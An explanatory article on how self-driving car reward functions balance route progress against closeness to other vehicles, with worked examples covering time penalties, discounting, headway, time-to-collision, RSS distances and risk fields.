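# Balancing route progress against closeness to other vehicles in the reward functions of self-driving cars

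## A driving reward with two terms

A self-driving car chooses its speed and steering several times a second. Engineers who build such a car by optimisation usually score these choices with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number at each time step to what just happened. Most reward functions for driving have one term that rewards progress along the route and another that penalises danger, in particular coming too close to other vehicles. The two aims often conflict, and the relative sizes of the terms then determine what the car does.

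A car has stopped at a junction without signals and must turn left across traffic onto a main road. A gap of about five seconds is coming, followed by dense traffic, and the next opening may be half a minute away. If the car goes, it makes progress on its route, but the next vehicle will arrive close behind it and may have to brake. If it waits, it loses only time. For road design, the Texas Department of Transportation's *13.5.2 Case B-Intersections with stop control on the minor road* allows a stopped passenger car 7.5 seconds to turn left onto a two-lane highway and 6.5 seconds to cross it or turn right, so that nobody on the main road has to stop. The British advice to drivers in *Using the road* is to wait until the gap is large enough to cross or join safely, which leaves them to judge how large that is. If a self-driving car is built to optimise a reward, someone has to put that judgement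 into numbers.

### Policy, reward and return

A car's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to what it does. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains the policy by trial and feedback. A computer runs the policy through many drives, mostly simulated, and adjusts it to maximize the average return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole drive.

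Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, trained policies on a scene very like the one above. Their simulated car goes straight over a crossing while four other vehicles hold their speed whatever it does. Every quarter of a second, the policy picks one of nine accelerations, from braking at 4 m/s² to speeding up at the same rate. The run ends when the car is across, when it hits something or after 20 seconds. The reward has two terms, a penalty for any departure from 5 m/s and a penalty for each other vehicle that grows steeply as the distance shrinks. With Xie and Liu's weights, standing still for one step incurs a penalty of 6 points, the same as having one vehicle about 4.1 metres away.

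Most training also uses a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Xie and Liu set it at 0.99. Because their steps are short, a reward 17 seconds away counts for half, and a reward a minute away for about 9 percent, so waiting at a junction reduces the value of every reward beyond it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat discounting as an aid to training and leave it out when they calculate which drives score highest under a reward function. A drive ends, so its rewards have a finite sum without discounting.

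Many cars use a motion planner instead of learning a policy in this way. The planner generates candidate paths, computes a cost for each and picks the one with the lowest cost. Knox and colleagues explain that the return is the cost multiplied by −1, so maximising one minimises the other, and everything about the balance between progress and closeness applies to planners too. For example, the planner in *Driving is a Game* (2025) scores 128 candidate paths with a collision cost and a distance cost of 1.5 each and a progress weight of 0.9.

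### Why the score has to be one number

Knox and colleagues list what driving well involves: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to combine all of these into a single real number, which is hard to avoid, though it may seem crude.

Suppose one drive takes 90 seconds and never comes near another vehicle, while a second drive takes 70 seconds and spends four of them too close to one. Separate scores for time and closeness cannot rank these drives, because each is better on one count. To rank them, someone has to choose a weight, which sets how many seconds of delay a second of closeness is worth. The second drive saves 20 seconds in exchange for four seconds of closeness, so it is better only if the weight is less than five.

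Ranking single drives from best to worst would still not be enough. Traffic is unpredictable, so the same policy may produce a smooth crossing one day and a crash another. Training compares policies by their average return, which depends on how much better or worse each drive is. Knowing only that a crash is worse than a late arrival does not settle whether one crash in ten thousand drives outweighs a minute saved on all the others. Some methods train without fixed weights, but somebody must usually still choose them before the car can drive.

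The common answer is a weighted sum:

reward = progress − λ × closeness − K × collision

The progress term rewards movement along the route, which designers may measure as distance covered, speed or arrival. The closeness term, weighted by λ (lambda), penalizes coming near another vehicle without touching it. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists two common measures of closeness: the time gap to the vehicle ahead, and time-to-collision, the seconds until two vehicles would touch if they kept their present motion. K is the one-time penalty for a collision. Most published rewards also include terms for comfort and traffic rules, which enter the sum in the same way.

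Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend both a continuous penalty for risky driving and a separate penalty for collisions. With only the collision penalty, a drive that narrowly misses another car scores the same as one that keeps well clear. The highway reward in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) uses both, penalizing short following distance and wrong speed and adding an extra penalty for a crash. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) has no penalty for closeness. A car gains 50 points for crossing, loses 300 for a collision and loses 5 for every time step in which neither happens, so a collision loses as many points as sixty steps of delay.

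Some designers leave closeness out on principle. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, part of the documentation for a highway simulator, describes a reward with a speed credit and a collision penalty but no term for following distance. The reasoning is that a policy trained to avoid crashes will keep back anyway, since the vehicle in front could brake at any time. This is a fair argument about crashes if the simulated vehicles in front brake hard often enough for the policy to learn from it, but it leaves out the effect on other people. National Highways' *Tailgating and how to avoid it* attributes one in eight collisions on the operator's English road network to driving too close. It also reports that drivers find this the most irritating or intimidating behaviour in other road users, an effect that a collision penalty does not measure.

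Only the ratios between the weights matter, so multiplying every term by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. The Farama Foundation claims the same for adding a constant to every reward, but that is guaranteed only if all drives last equally long. Its own simulator forbids negative rewards because a car that loses points at every step may do best by crashing early to end the drive. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the work they reviewed adds the terms without explicit weights. In such a sum the units act as weights, so progress counts a thousand times as much when it is measured in metres instead of kilometres.

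### Where progress and closeness conflict

In a sense, the two terms conflict as soon as the car starts moving. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a vehicle must move to reach its destination, but that moving raises the risk. Over a real drive, though, the conflict varies greatly, and it is strong wherever the car can get ahead only by using road that another vehicle is about to need.

In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained several policies on recorded traffic with a single reward function, which rewarded speed towards the goal and gave an increasingly steep penalty as other vehicles came inside a safe margin. Three of the policies then attempted the same motorway merge with another vehicle alongside. One accelerated into the space the other vehicle occupied and crashed. Another yielded and merged behind, but then followed too closely. The third lined itself up early,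 sped up smoothly and merged in front. The policies differed only in which training examples they had seen most often, so the reward weights cannot explain why they behaved differently, though the weights do determine which of the three outcomes scores best.

In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) used recordings from all-way-stop junctions to measure the time between the first vehicle leaving the spot where two paths cross and the second vehicle reaching it. When a human driver went first, Waymo's automated cars followed 5.33 seconds later on average and Lyft's 7.35 seconds later. Human drivers following other human drivers left average gaps of 4.08 seconds in the Waymo recordings and 4.68 seconds in the Lyft recordings. The automated cars thus kept a larger margin but took between one and three seconds longer per crossing, which Rahmani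 and colleagues note may lower efficiency. These gaps do not show how either company weights progress against closeness, since a car that is merely slow to pull away would also leave a longer gap.

Overtaking can have higher stakes. A car stuck behind a vehicle doing 10 m/s takes 100 seconds to travel a kilometre. If it overtakes at the start and drives at 15 m/s, it takes about 67 seconds. To save that half-minute, it has to pull out, drive alongside and move back in, all close to the other vehicle.

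In steady car-following, by contrast, moving closer to the car ahead gains progress only once. Time headway is the time between two vehicles passing the same point. The distance a driver keeps is roughly a standstill gap plus speed multiplied by headway, the formula used in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026). At 20 m/s, a car that cuts its headway from two seconds to one therefore gains 20 metres. After that, it is again limited to the leader's speed. According to a theorem in *Fundamental theorems of traffic flow* (2022), headway stays constant only if the follower repeats the leader's motion at each place. The car arrives one second earlier but spends the rest of the drive too close, so even a small closeness penalty is enough to outweigh the progress gained.

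*Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats short headway as efficiency in itself. Its headway score peaks near 1.3 seconds, a value fitted to 1,341 recorded car-following events. Shorter headways let more vehicles through a lane in an hour, but a progress term for one car does not measure that benefit to the traffic as a whole.

### The running example

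One small example will serve for all the later calculations. The car has a route of 1 km, worth 10 points in full and credited evenly, so that each metre brings 0.01 point. The other quantities are these:

| Symbol | What it stands for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λ | closeness cost, per second spent inside a two-second margin | left open |
| K | collision penalty | 100 points at first |
| c | time cost, per second of driving or waiting | 0.1 point, where one is used |

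The return for a drive is then:

return = 10 × (share of the route covered) − λ × (seconds inside the margin) − c × (seconds taken) − K (if the car crashes)

Rewards are not discounted. The drive ends when the car arrives or collides, and the car keeps the progress points it has earned by then. A car that never sets out scores zero.

The two-second margin comes from ordinary driving advice. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* recommends a gap of at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front on fast roads, and at least double that in the wet. Other countries use different values. The 2019 car-following study cites a recommended 1.8 seconds in Germany, with fines below 0.9, and a threshold for fines of 1 second in Sweden. Where paths cross, the car is inside the margin if one vehicle reaches the shared spot less than two seconds after the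 other leaves it. All the point values are round numbers for easy arithmetic, and K in particular is only a starting value.

The weights have to make the car both safe and useful. If λ or K is too low, the car will force its way into gaps, and if λ is too high, it may wait at the junction indefinitely. Designers usually choose weights by trial and error. The junction reward in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026), which combines route progress with charges for low time-to-collision and for crashes, got its weights from repeated training runs, with safety given priority. Abouelazm and colleagues see no intuitive guide to the right balance. It is also unclear how to tell whether a given set of weights is right, and Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether one reward function serves the people affected better than another. The exact weights may matter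 less than this suggests, since changing the planner's weights in *Driving is a Game* made little difference to benchmark results, whereas removing the progress term worsened them the most. But a benchmark score also combines progress and safety using weights that somebody chose.

A higher return does not guarantee fewer crashes. Xie and Liu trained policies by four methods on their two-term reward and ran each method's policies through 20,000 test crossings. Deep Q-Network came slightly closer to the best known return than Fitted Value Iteration, but its policies crashed 79 times, compared with 20 for Fitted Value Iteration. Crashes were so rare under both methods that they had little effect on the average return.

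## How progress along the route is measured

The running example gives the same fraction of a point for every metre of route. Published reward functions more often use speed than distance. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* covers around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. By its list of reward terms, 59 of them reward speed or penalise departures from a target speed, 26 give a bonus for arriving, and only 14 credit distance travelled. Speed is also the most common measure in the smaller set that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed, where eight papers use it as a stand-in for progress, five use distance, and five penalise departures from a target speed.

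In the table, v is the car's speed, s is how far it has travelled along the planned route, and L is the length of the route. The last column assumes that rewards are undiscounted and that the car still completes its route after the wait.

| Measure | Credit at each step | Does a 30-second wait lose points? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | v | No |
| Target speed | minus the difference between v and the target | Yes |
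| Distance along the route | s now − s one step ago | No |
| Share of the route | (s now − s one step ago) / L | No |
| Waypoints | a fixed bonus for each new waypoint passed | No |
| Arrival | one bonus at the destination | No |
| Cost per second | −c × length of the step, until arrival | Yes |

### Speed

On a fixed route, a reward for speed at each step adds up to a reward for distance, because a car that drives twice as fast receives twice as much per step for half as many steps. Knox and colleagues work through a reward from a racing game that credits the speed in km/h 30 times a second. On a 9.87 km track, the total is 9.87 × 3,600 × 30 = 1,065,960 points, whatever the car's speed. Driving faster raises the total only if the drive lasts a fixed time or has no end.

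If the reward at each step is proportional to speed, the total for a kilometre is the same at any speed. Subtracting a constant from each step's reward makes the total higher for faster driving. One reward that Knox and colleagues examined gives (v − 40)/40 per step at speeds between 40 and 80 km/h, which is v/40 minus one point. The v/40 term adds up to distance, and the subtracted point penalises time. At 30 steps a second, driving a kilometre earns 1,350 points at 80 km/h and 900 at 60 km/h.

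Speed also has no direction, so a car can drive away from its destination and still earn credit for progress. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a major problem. *SECANT* (2021) credits only the part of the car's velocity that points along the road, so driving the wrong way loses points. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, multiply their speed and distance credits by an indicator of whether the car is going the right way.

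Rewarding progress can also unintentionally encourage speeding. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the researchers gave speed a large reward so that the vehicle would drive fast and far. The trained vehicle only accelerated and soon crashed, so they reduced the weight. A smaller weight reduces the incentive to speed but, unlike a cap, doesn't define any speed as too fast. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) caps the distance credited per step at what a car could cover at the local speed limit. At the default limit of 13.9 m/s, that is 1.39 metres per 0.1-second step. A car doing 20 m/s then gets about 30 percent less progress credit per kilometre than a car at the limit, because it earns the same maximum per step over fewer steps.

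A target speed discourages driving too slowly or too fast, but the designer has to choose the target. Abouelazm and colleagues object that designers often fix it at the speed limit and ignore traffic and weather. A car stuck behind a slow vehicle then loses points at every step, however well it drives, and can recover them only by overtaking. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) at least adjusts the target to the bends in the road. In the last stage of training, the target is 6.5 m/s on straights and falls to 2.5 m/s in the tightest bends.

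A speed term that gives credit at each step can reward a car for driving too slowly, a flaw that a penalty set to zero at the target speed does not have. One reward function in Knox and colleagues' set gives a full point per step at the target speed and less as the car departs from it, by the formula 1 − difference/40. They calculate that a car earns 1,200 points for a kilometre at a target of 30 km/h. By the same formula, a car driving at 15 km/h would earn 1,500, since it would collect five-eighths of a point per step for twice as many steps. Cars could not exploit this in training only because the simulated drives had no destination and continued until something went wrong.

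*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) scores a vehicle's progress along its route separately from its speed. Each simulated vehicle has its own target speed and loses points for departing from it. The reward function divides progress credit by speed, so fast vehicles do not score higher just for covering more distance.

### Distance along the planned route

The distance credit at each step is the remaining route length one step ago minus the remaining route length now. When the credits are added up over a drive, the intermediate lengths cancel, which leaves the remaining length at the start minus the remaining length at the end. A car that drives in a circle therefore earns no net credit.

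This holds only if the penalty for moving backwards equals the reward for moving forwards. Otherwise the car can drive in circles and collect the same credit repeatedly, which Knox and colleagues describe as a common loophole in reinforcement learning. They found no blatant case in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers tuned their rewards by trial and error and would have noticed one. *OVRL-V2* (2023) documents a case in robot navigation, where the reward included credit for turning towards the goal, but only within a set radius of it. Turning away outside the radius carried no penalty, so the trained agent repeatedly entered and left the radius to collect the credit.

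*Beyond Policy Support* sets the credit for backward movement to zero, so here too a car could in principle reverse ten metres without penalty and then be credited a second time for covering them. This probably matters little in that work, since the policy learns from recorded drives and training penalises it for straying far from them. Saleem and Kim penalise backward movement at the same rate as they credit forward movement. They divide the distance gained in each 0.05-second step by 0.35 metres and limit the result to between −1 and 1, so the credit per step stops rising at 7 m/s.

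Distance also has to be measured along the road. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer route distance to straight-line distance because the way to a destination is seldom straight. Under a straight-line measure, a car in a one-way system may lose points for taking the only legal route.

Saleem and Kim's comparison suggests that the reference line can matter a lot. They trained three systems in CARLA and gave all three the upcoming route as an input, but only their own system's reward scored the car against that route. The other two rewards scored position and heading relative to the lane, and a car can keep to its lane but still take the wrong turning. On routes of 100 to 150 metres, their system reached the destination in all 20 test drives, while the others reached it in one and two. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because the systems also differed in other ways, including their sensors,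 and Saleem and Kim trained each only once.

The running example measures progress as the share of the route completed, which is the distance covered along the route divided by its length. Every completed trip therefore earns the same progress reward, but each metre earns less on a longer route. Suppose the car loses half a point for each second inside the two-second margin. If completing either route earns 10 points, one such second cancels 50 metres of progress on the 1 km route and 500 metres on a 10 km route. With credit per metre, it would cancel the same distance on both.

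### Half a trip and half the trips

Knox and colleagues use a thought experiment to show the problem with crediting every metre equally. One car always stops halfway along the route, while another completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. Both cover half the route on average, so both average 5 points in the running example. A penalty per second does not separate them either, because at 10 m/s the first car drives for 50 seconds on every trip and the second for 100 seconds on half of its trips. Yet Knox and colleagues would much rather commute with a service that cancels half the time than with one that always drops them halfway.

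One suggestion is to base the credit for progress on how much the passenger values being at a given place. That value is probably lowest far from both the pick-up point and the destination. It also depends on the purpose of the trip. A passenger going to a chemist's may need urgent medicine or just want a snack, and the car will not usually know which. Passengers could choose to tell the car if arriving matters a great deal.

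A bonus for arrival is a cruder remedy. With an extra 10 points for reaching the destination, the car that completes half its trips averages 10 points and the car that stops halfway still averages 5. Bonus sizes vary widely. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for reaching the far side of a junction and deducts 50 for a collision. An untrained policy rarely arrives, so it can learn almost nothing from a bonus alone.

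Designers add credit for partial progress along the route. One paper in Abouelazm and colleagues' review rewards the car for reaching 40 and 60 percent of the route. *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (2025) sets intermediate goals and gives a bonus for reaching each one, plus credit for getting closer to it. In *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026), the car gets credit for each waypoint it passes. If waypoints are closer together in bends, the car gets more credit per metre there than on straight road. If it can collect the same waypoint twice, it can gain extra credit by driving in circles.

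### Where the pressure to hurry comes from

At the junction in the running example, a car that goes at once and a car that waits 30 seconds both finish with 10 points of progress, so distance credit doesn't reward hurrying. If taking the early gap incurs any closeness penalty, waiting scores higher, even if the wait is ten minutes. Racing has the same problem. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) uses distance along the centre line as a substitute for lap time, but a complete lap covers the same distance at any speed. The incentive to drive faster has to come from another part of the training, such as discounting.

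The explicit way to add time pressure is a penalty per second. In the running example, the penalty is 0.1 point per second, so the 30-second wait loses 3 points, nearly a third of the value of the trip. Published penalties are hard to compare because papers state them per step, and steps differ in length. Among the rewards that Knox and colleagues list, one subtracts 0.1 point per step of 0.1 seconds, or a whole point per second. Another subtracts 0.01 point per step of 0.2 seconds and gives 1 point for arriving, so 20 seconds of delay cancel the reward for arriving.

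A time penalty can also be too small to matter. A third reward in their list gives points at each step equal to the car's speed in m/s, up to 5 m/s, reduces the credit above that speed, and subtracts 0.1 point per step as a time penalty. Crossing a 125-metre roundabout course earns 1,225 points at 5 m/s and 1,200 at half that speed, so doubling the journey time lowers the score by only 2 percent.

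Saleem and Kim penalize the car only for standing still. In the later stages of training, the penalty starts after 1.25 seconds below 0.6 m/s and grows over the next four seconds until it cancels the reward for a full step of progress. The penalty is turned off at red lights, but not when the car is giving way to traffic. Their simulated town had no other vehicles, so the car never had to give way, but at the junction in the running example it would lose points for most of its wait.

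A time limit encourages faster driving only when it is tight. Several of the CARLA tasks that Knox and colleagues describe allow as long as the route would take at 10 km/h, which is six minutes for a kilometre. A car that needs 100 seconds to drive that kilometre can wait more than four minutes and still finish in time. Even a car that runs out of time may lose little. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists 28 papers that end the drive on a timeout but only four that penalise it. One project in Knox and colleagues' set discards any drive that reaches the limit, so its policy learns nothing from drives that were too slow.

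The third source of time pressure is the discount factor, and how strongly it presses depends on the length of a step. With a factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, 30 seconds are 300 steps, and 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. A point earned 30 seconds later is therefore worth a twentieth of a point now. Most of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely use 0.99, but their steps last anywhere from 0.033 to 2 seconds:

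| Length of one step | Time for a point to lose half its value | Value now of a point earned 30 s later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.033 s | 2.3 s | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 s | 3.4 s | 0.002 |
| 0.1 s | 6.9 s | 0.05 |
| 0.2 s | 14 s | 0.22 |
| 0.4 s | 28 s | 0.47 |
| 2 s | 138 s | 0.86 |

The discount factor thus acts as a hidden weight. In the running example, a car that drives its kilometre at 10 m/s and earns 0.1 point per second collects 10 points without discounting. With a factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the trip is worth about 1 point at the start, and only 0.05 if the car first waits for 30 seconds. The wait lowers the trip's value by 0.95 point, although the reward function has no term for time. A collision three seconds ahead still counts for 74 of its 100 points. Discounting therefore raises the collision penalty from 10 to about 74 times the value of the trip, even though K is unchanged.

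Discounting can also change which of two reward terms is larger. On a 150-metre route in the last stage of training, Saleem and Kim's arrival bonus is 1,560 points, about five times the total progress credit. They use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, with steps of 0.05 seconds. At 6.5 m/s the drive takes 23 seconds, so at the start the discounted bonus is worth about 15 points and the discounted progress credit about 69. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the factor would have to be about 0.9988 for a point earned a minute later to be worth half as much as one earned now.

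## How closeness to other vehicles becomes a cost

To penalize closeness, a designer has to decide which vehicles count, whether to measure the gap in metres or seconds, and how steeply the penalty should rise as the gap shrinks. The running example uses a crude penalty of λ points for every second inside a two-second margin. Published rewards range from no penalty before contact to a field of risk around every vehicle. Most of the more complex measures exist because a simpler one ignores something that matters on the road.

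### Contact and distance

The crudest reward charges only for contact. The Farama Foundation's documentation gives the general form as

reward = a × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b × collision

where v is the car's speed, v_min and v_max are the ends of its speed range, a and b are weights, and the collision term is 1 on contact and 0 otherwise. A recent planner, *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), has a similar reward. A drive without a collision earns its rate of progress, and a drive with one scores −1. The paper gives two reasons for leaving out everything else. More signals complicate the training, and progress is among the measures that conflict most with avoiding collisions, since a planner can stay out of trouble by crawling. The planner does judge closeness, but outside the reward. A separate learned component estimates whether a proposed move will lead to a collision within the next few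 steps, so that the planner can correct it.

Reward functions still usually penalise only collisions. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists 72 papers that penalise collisions and only three with a general term for the distance to nearby obstacles. A few others penalise short following distances, low time-to-collision or near misses with pedestrians. *REAP* (2026), which trains a car to park, penalises predicted collisions as well as actual ones. It also adds a distance term, because a policy may otherwise learn to drive extremely close to obstacles without ever being on course to hit them.

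The simplest distance term gives the car a fixed penalty whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead is shorter than a threshold, such as 10 metres. The car covers 10 metres in two seconds at 5 m/s but in half a second at 20 m/s, when it would need 25 metres to stop even if it braked at 8 m/s² without delay. A threshold long enough for a motorway would penalise every car in a city queue. The penalty is also constant inside the threshold, so it doesn't increase as the gap shrinks from nine metres to one.

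A smooth curve removes the flat part. Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, trained a motorway policy with an exponential penalty:

closeness = e^−(d − d₀) if the other vehicle is in the same lane, otherwise 0

Here d is the distance to the other vehicle in metres and d₀ is a minimum safe distance. At d₀ the penalty reaches 1, and the situation also counts as a crash, which subtracts another 20 points. The penalty falls to 0.37 one metre beyond d₀ and to 0.05 three metres beyond it. The speed term is much larger. A car with a target speed of 21 m/s that has to follow another vehicle at 17 m/s loses 8 points at every one-second step.

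This exponential penalty still does not account for speed or for vehicles in the next lane, however near they are. Makantasis and colleagues added safety rules outside the reward. One makes the car brake if its time gap to the vehicle ahead is less than twice the difference in speed divided by the car's maximum deceleration. Another prevents it from moving in front of a faster vehicle. Without these rules, the policy crashed in 2 to 4 percent of simulated drives, depending on the traffic. Adding the rules eliminated the crashes and lowered average speed by at most 0.17 m/s. However, the braking rule requires no time gap when both vehicles travel at the same speed.

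### Gaps measured in time

Time headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed, ignoring vehicle length. The reward in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) encourages a suitable time gap, and also subtracts 100 points for a collision and 1 point whenever the car is slower than 0.2 m/s. The two-second margin in the running example is also a headway threshold, so the distance it requires grows with speed, from 12 metres at 6 m/s to 40 metres at 20 m/s.

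Headway does not depend on the speed of the vehicle in front. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind another vehicle. Its headway is two seconds whether the other vehicle is also travelling at 20 m/s or has broken down in the lane. The car can carry on in the first case, but in the second it must immediately brake at 5 m/s² to avoid a crash.

Time-to-collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, separates these cases. It is two seconds for the broken-down vehicle and infinite for the moving one. But it is also infinite for two cars travelling 5 metres apart at the same speed of 30 m/s. If the leader then brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower does not react, they collide after 1.1 seconds. A reward that penalises only low time-to-collision therefore does not penalise tailgating at a matched speed until the leader slows down.

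The threshold at which a closeness penalty begins matters as well as the measure of closeness. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained simulated vehicles that lose 0.1 point for every tenth of a second in which time-to-collision is below a threshold, so one second below it cancels the 1 point a vehicle earns for reaching its goal. The threshold was 1 second for aggressive vehicles, 3 for normal ones and 8 for cautious ones. In dense motorway traffic, the aggressive vehicles tailgated one another, while the cautious ones kept noticeably larger gaps. At one junction, a cautious vehicle waited at the entrance for the whole simulation to let crossing traffic pass, where the human driver in the original recording had gone straight in. The three styles also had different speed limits and collision penalties, so the threshold was not the only cause of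 these differences.

A single threshold can treat a time-to-collision of 2.9 seconds the same as one of 0.3 seconds. *Beyond Policy Support* instead lowers the reward in two stages as time-to-collision falls. It first multiplies the progress credit by a factor that drops from 1 to no lower than 0.1, so a risky step forward still earns some credit. When the situation is nearly critical, it also applies a separate penalty, which can make the score for the step negative.

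All these measures also depend on which vehicle the designer applies them to. In the running example, the car turning onto the main road may have no vehicle ahead of it and still end up too close to one behind. A term for the car's own following distance would miss that vehicle. The margin in the running example covers it because the margin applies wherever two paths meet, whichever vehicle gets there first.

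### The worst-case stopping distance

Headway and time-to-collision both describe how the vehicles are moving now. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) instead considered what the vehicle in front might do next. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. It defines a safe following distance as one from which the follower can avoid a crash in a specified worst case.

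In that case the leader suddenly brakes at b_max until it stops. The follower needs a response time ρ (rho) before it reacts, and spends that time accelerating at a_max. It then brakes at b_min, the weakest braking the model allows. The safe distance is the road the follower uses up minus the road the leader uses up:

d_safe = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_max × ρ² + (v_r + a_max × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

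where v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. A negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance covered before the follower reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. For two cars driving towards each other, both stopping distances add up instead.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower which obeys the model will never hit the car in front. The follower must start braking at b_min or harder within ρ seconds of the gap becoming unsafe, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and the proof shows that the required braking ends each unsafe episode without contact. The guarantee fails if the leader brakes harder than b_max or drives backwards.

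The table compares the measures in four situations. The RSS distances use a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 6 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. These values come from *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025), by the group that wrote the 2024 review of reward functions.

| Rear car | Front car | Gap | Headway | Time-to-collision | RSS safe distance |
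|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 6 m/s | 10 m | 1.7 s | infinite | 7.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 10 m | 0.5 s | infinite | 40.7 m |
| 20 m/s | stopped | 40 m | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 65.7 m |
| 15 m/s | 5 m/s | 25 m | 1.7 s | 2.5 s | 38.5 m |

The last row could be the junction again, just after the car has turned in front of a faster vehicle. RSS is the only one of the three measures that flags the second row and also distinguishes the first and last rows by more than their closing speed. Under RSS, 10 metres is enough at 6 m/s, but 25 metres is far too little when the rear car is travelling at 15 m/s. With the parameters used here, the RSS distance at 20 m/s equals about two seconds of headway, close to the usual advice to drivers, but it would not with other parameters.

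Those parameters already trade safety against progress before any weight λ is applied. A higher b_max covers more of the braking that real cars can do, but it lengthens the gap. In the extreme, the model treats every vehicle ahead as stationary. The distance at 20 m/s then rises from 40.7 to 65.7 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. They want regulators to set the values because these determine what one driver may assume about another.

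### A risk field around each vehicle

RSS says whether a gap is safe. A reward also needs to know how bad an unsafe gap is, and how to treat a vehicle that is diagonally ahead or alongside. Abouelazm and colleagues turn the RSS distance into a graded penalty, using a formula whose level curves are roughly elliptical:

risk = [ ((|d_x| − c_x) / r_x)^P_x + ((|d_y| − c_y) / r_y)^P_y + 1 ]^−P

The distances d_x and d_y are measured between the centres of the two vehicles, along and across the road respectively. The terms c_x and c_y are half the vehicles' combined length and width, so |d_x| − c_x is the bumper-to-bumper gap. The radii r_x and r_y are the clearances the car should keep. The exponents set the shape of the field, and P is 4.

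The risk is 1 where the vehicles touch and drops towards zero outside the radius. P_x is 4 and P_y is 2 for vehicles going the same way, where the gap ahead matters most. The exponents swap for oncoming vehicles and fixed obstacles, because the car needs room at the side. The printed formula wrongly lowers the risk when two cars are exactly in line, because the sideways difference is then negative and an even power turns it into a large positive number. A working version presumably sets negative differences to zero.

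For a car behind another, r_x is the RSS distance. Abouelazm and colleagues cap the speed at 6 m/s, so take both cars at that speed:

- Before it reacts, the follower covers 6 × 0.3 + ½ × 6 × 0.3² = 2.07 metres.
- It is then doing 7.8 m/s and needs 7.8² / 8 = 7.61 metres to stop.
- The leader stops in 6² / 16 = 2.25 metres.

The radius is 2.07 + 7.61 − 2.25, or about 7.4 metres. When the cars are in line, the sideways term is zero and the risk at that distance is 0.06. The risk is 0.78 at half the distance and below 0.001 at one and a half times the distance. The field therefore acts almost like a threshold, though the risk changes gradually around it and the radius depends on the speed of both cars. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the radius grows to 9.7 metres.

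Abouelazm and colleagues add a second field with fixed radii, 2 metres lengthwise and half a metre sideways, so that the car keeps some clearance even at walking pace. Each field has a weight of 0.5. Where paths cross, they replace the speed-dependent field with time-to-collision, on the pessimistic assumption that both vehicles accelerate towards each other:

risk = −log₁₀(TTC / 7), never less than 0 or more than 1

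This gives no penalty at 7 seconds or more, a penalty of 0.30 at 3.5 seconds, and the full penalty at 0.7 seconds or less. The penalty at each step depends only on the most dangerous vehicle, so a car near five others gets the same penalty as a car near only the most dangerous of them.

The risk term then enters a reward with several levels of priority. Abouelazm and colleagues borrow the levels from schemes that rank rules strictly, but they still sum the terms. They scale the terms to a common range, then give each level a quarter of the weight of the one above. Progress and risk share the top level, with a weight of 1. Keeping to the lane centre and to a desired speed of 4 m/s has a weight of 0.25, and comfort has a weight of 0.0625. Breaking a traffic rule subtracts one point per step.

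The progress reward is at most 1 point per step, reached at 6 m/s, and the risk penalty is also at most 1, so the two cancel for a car at full speed and full risk. A car that follows another at 6 m/s with half the RSS distance gains 1 point and loses about 0.39. It still scores higher than it would standing still, but it could follow at the same speed from further back and lose almost nothing.

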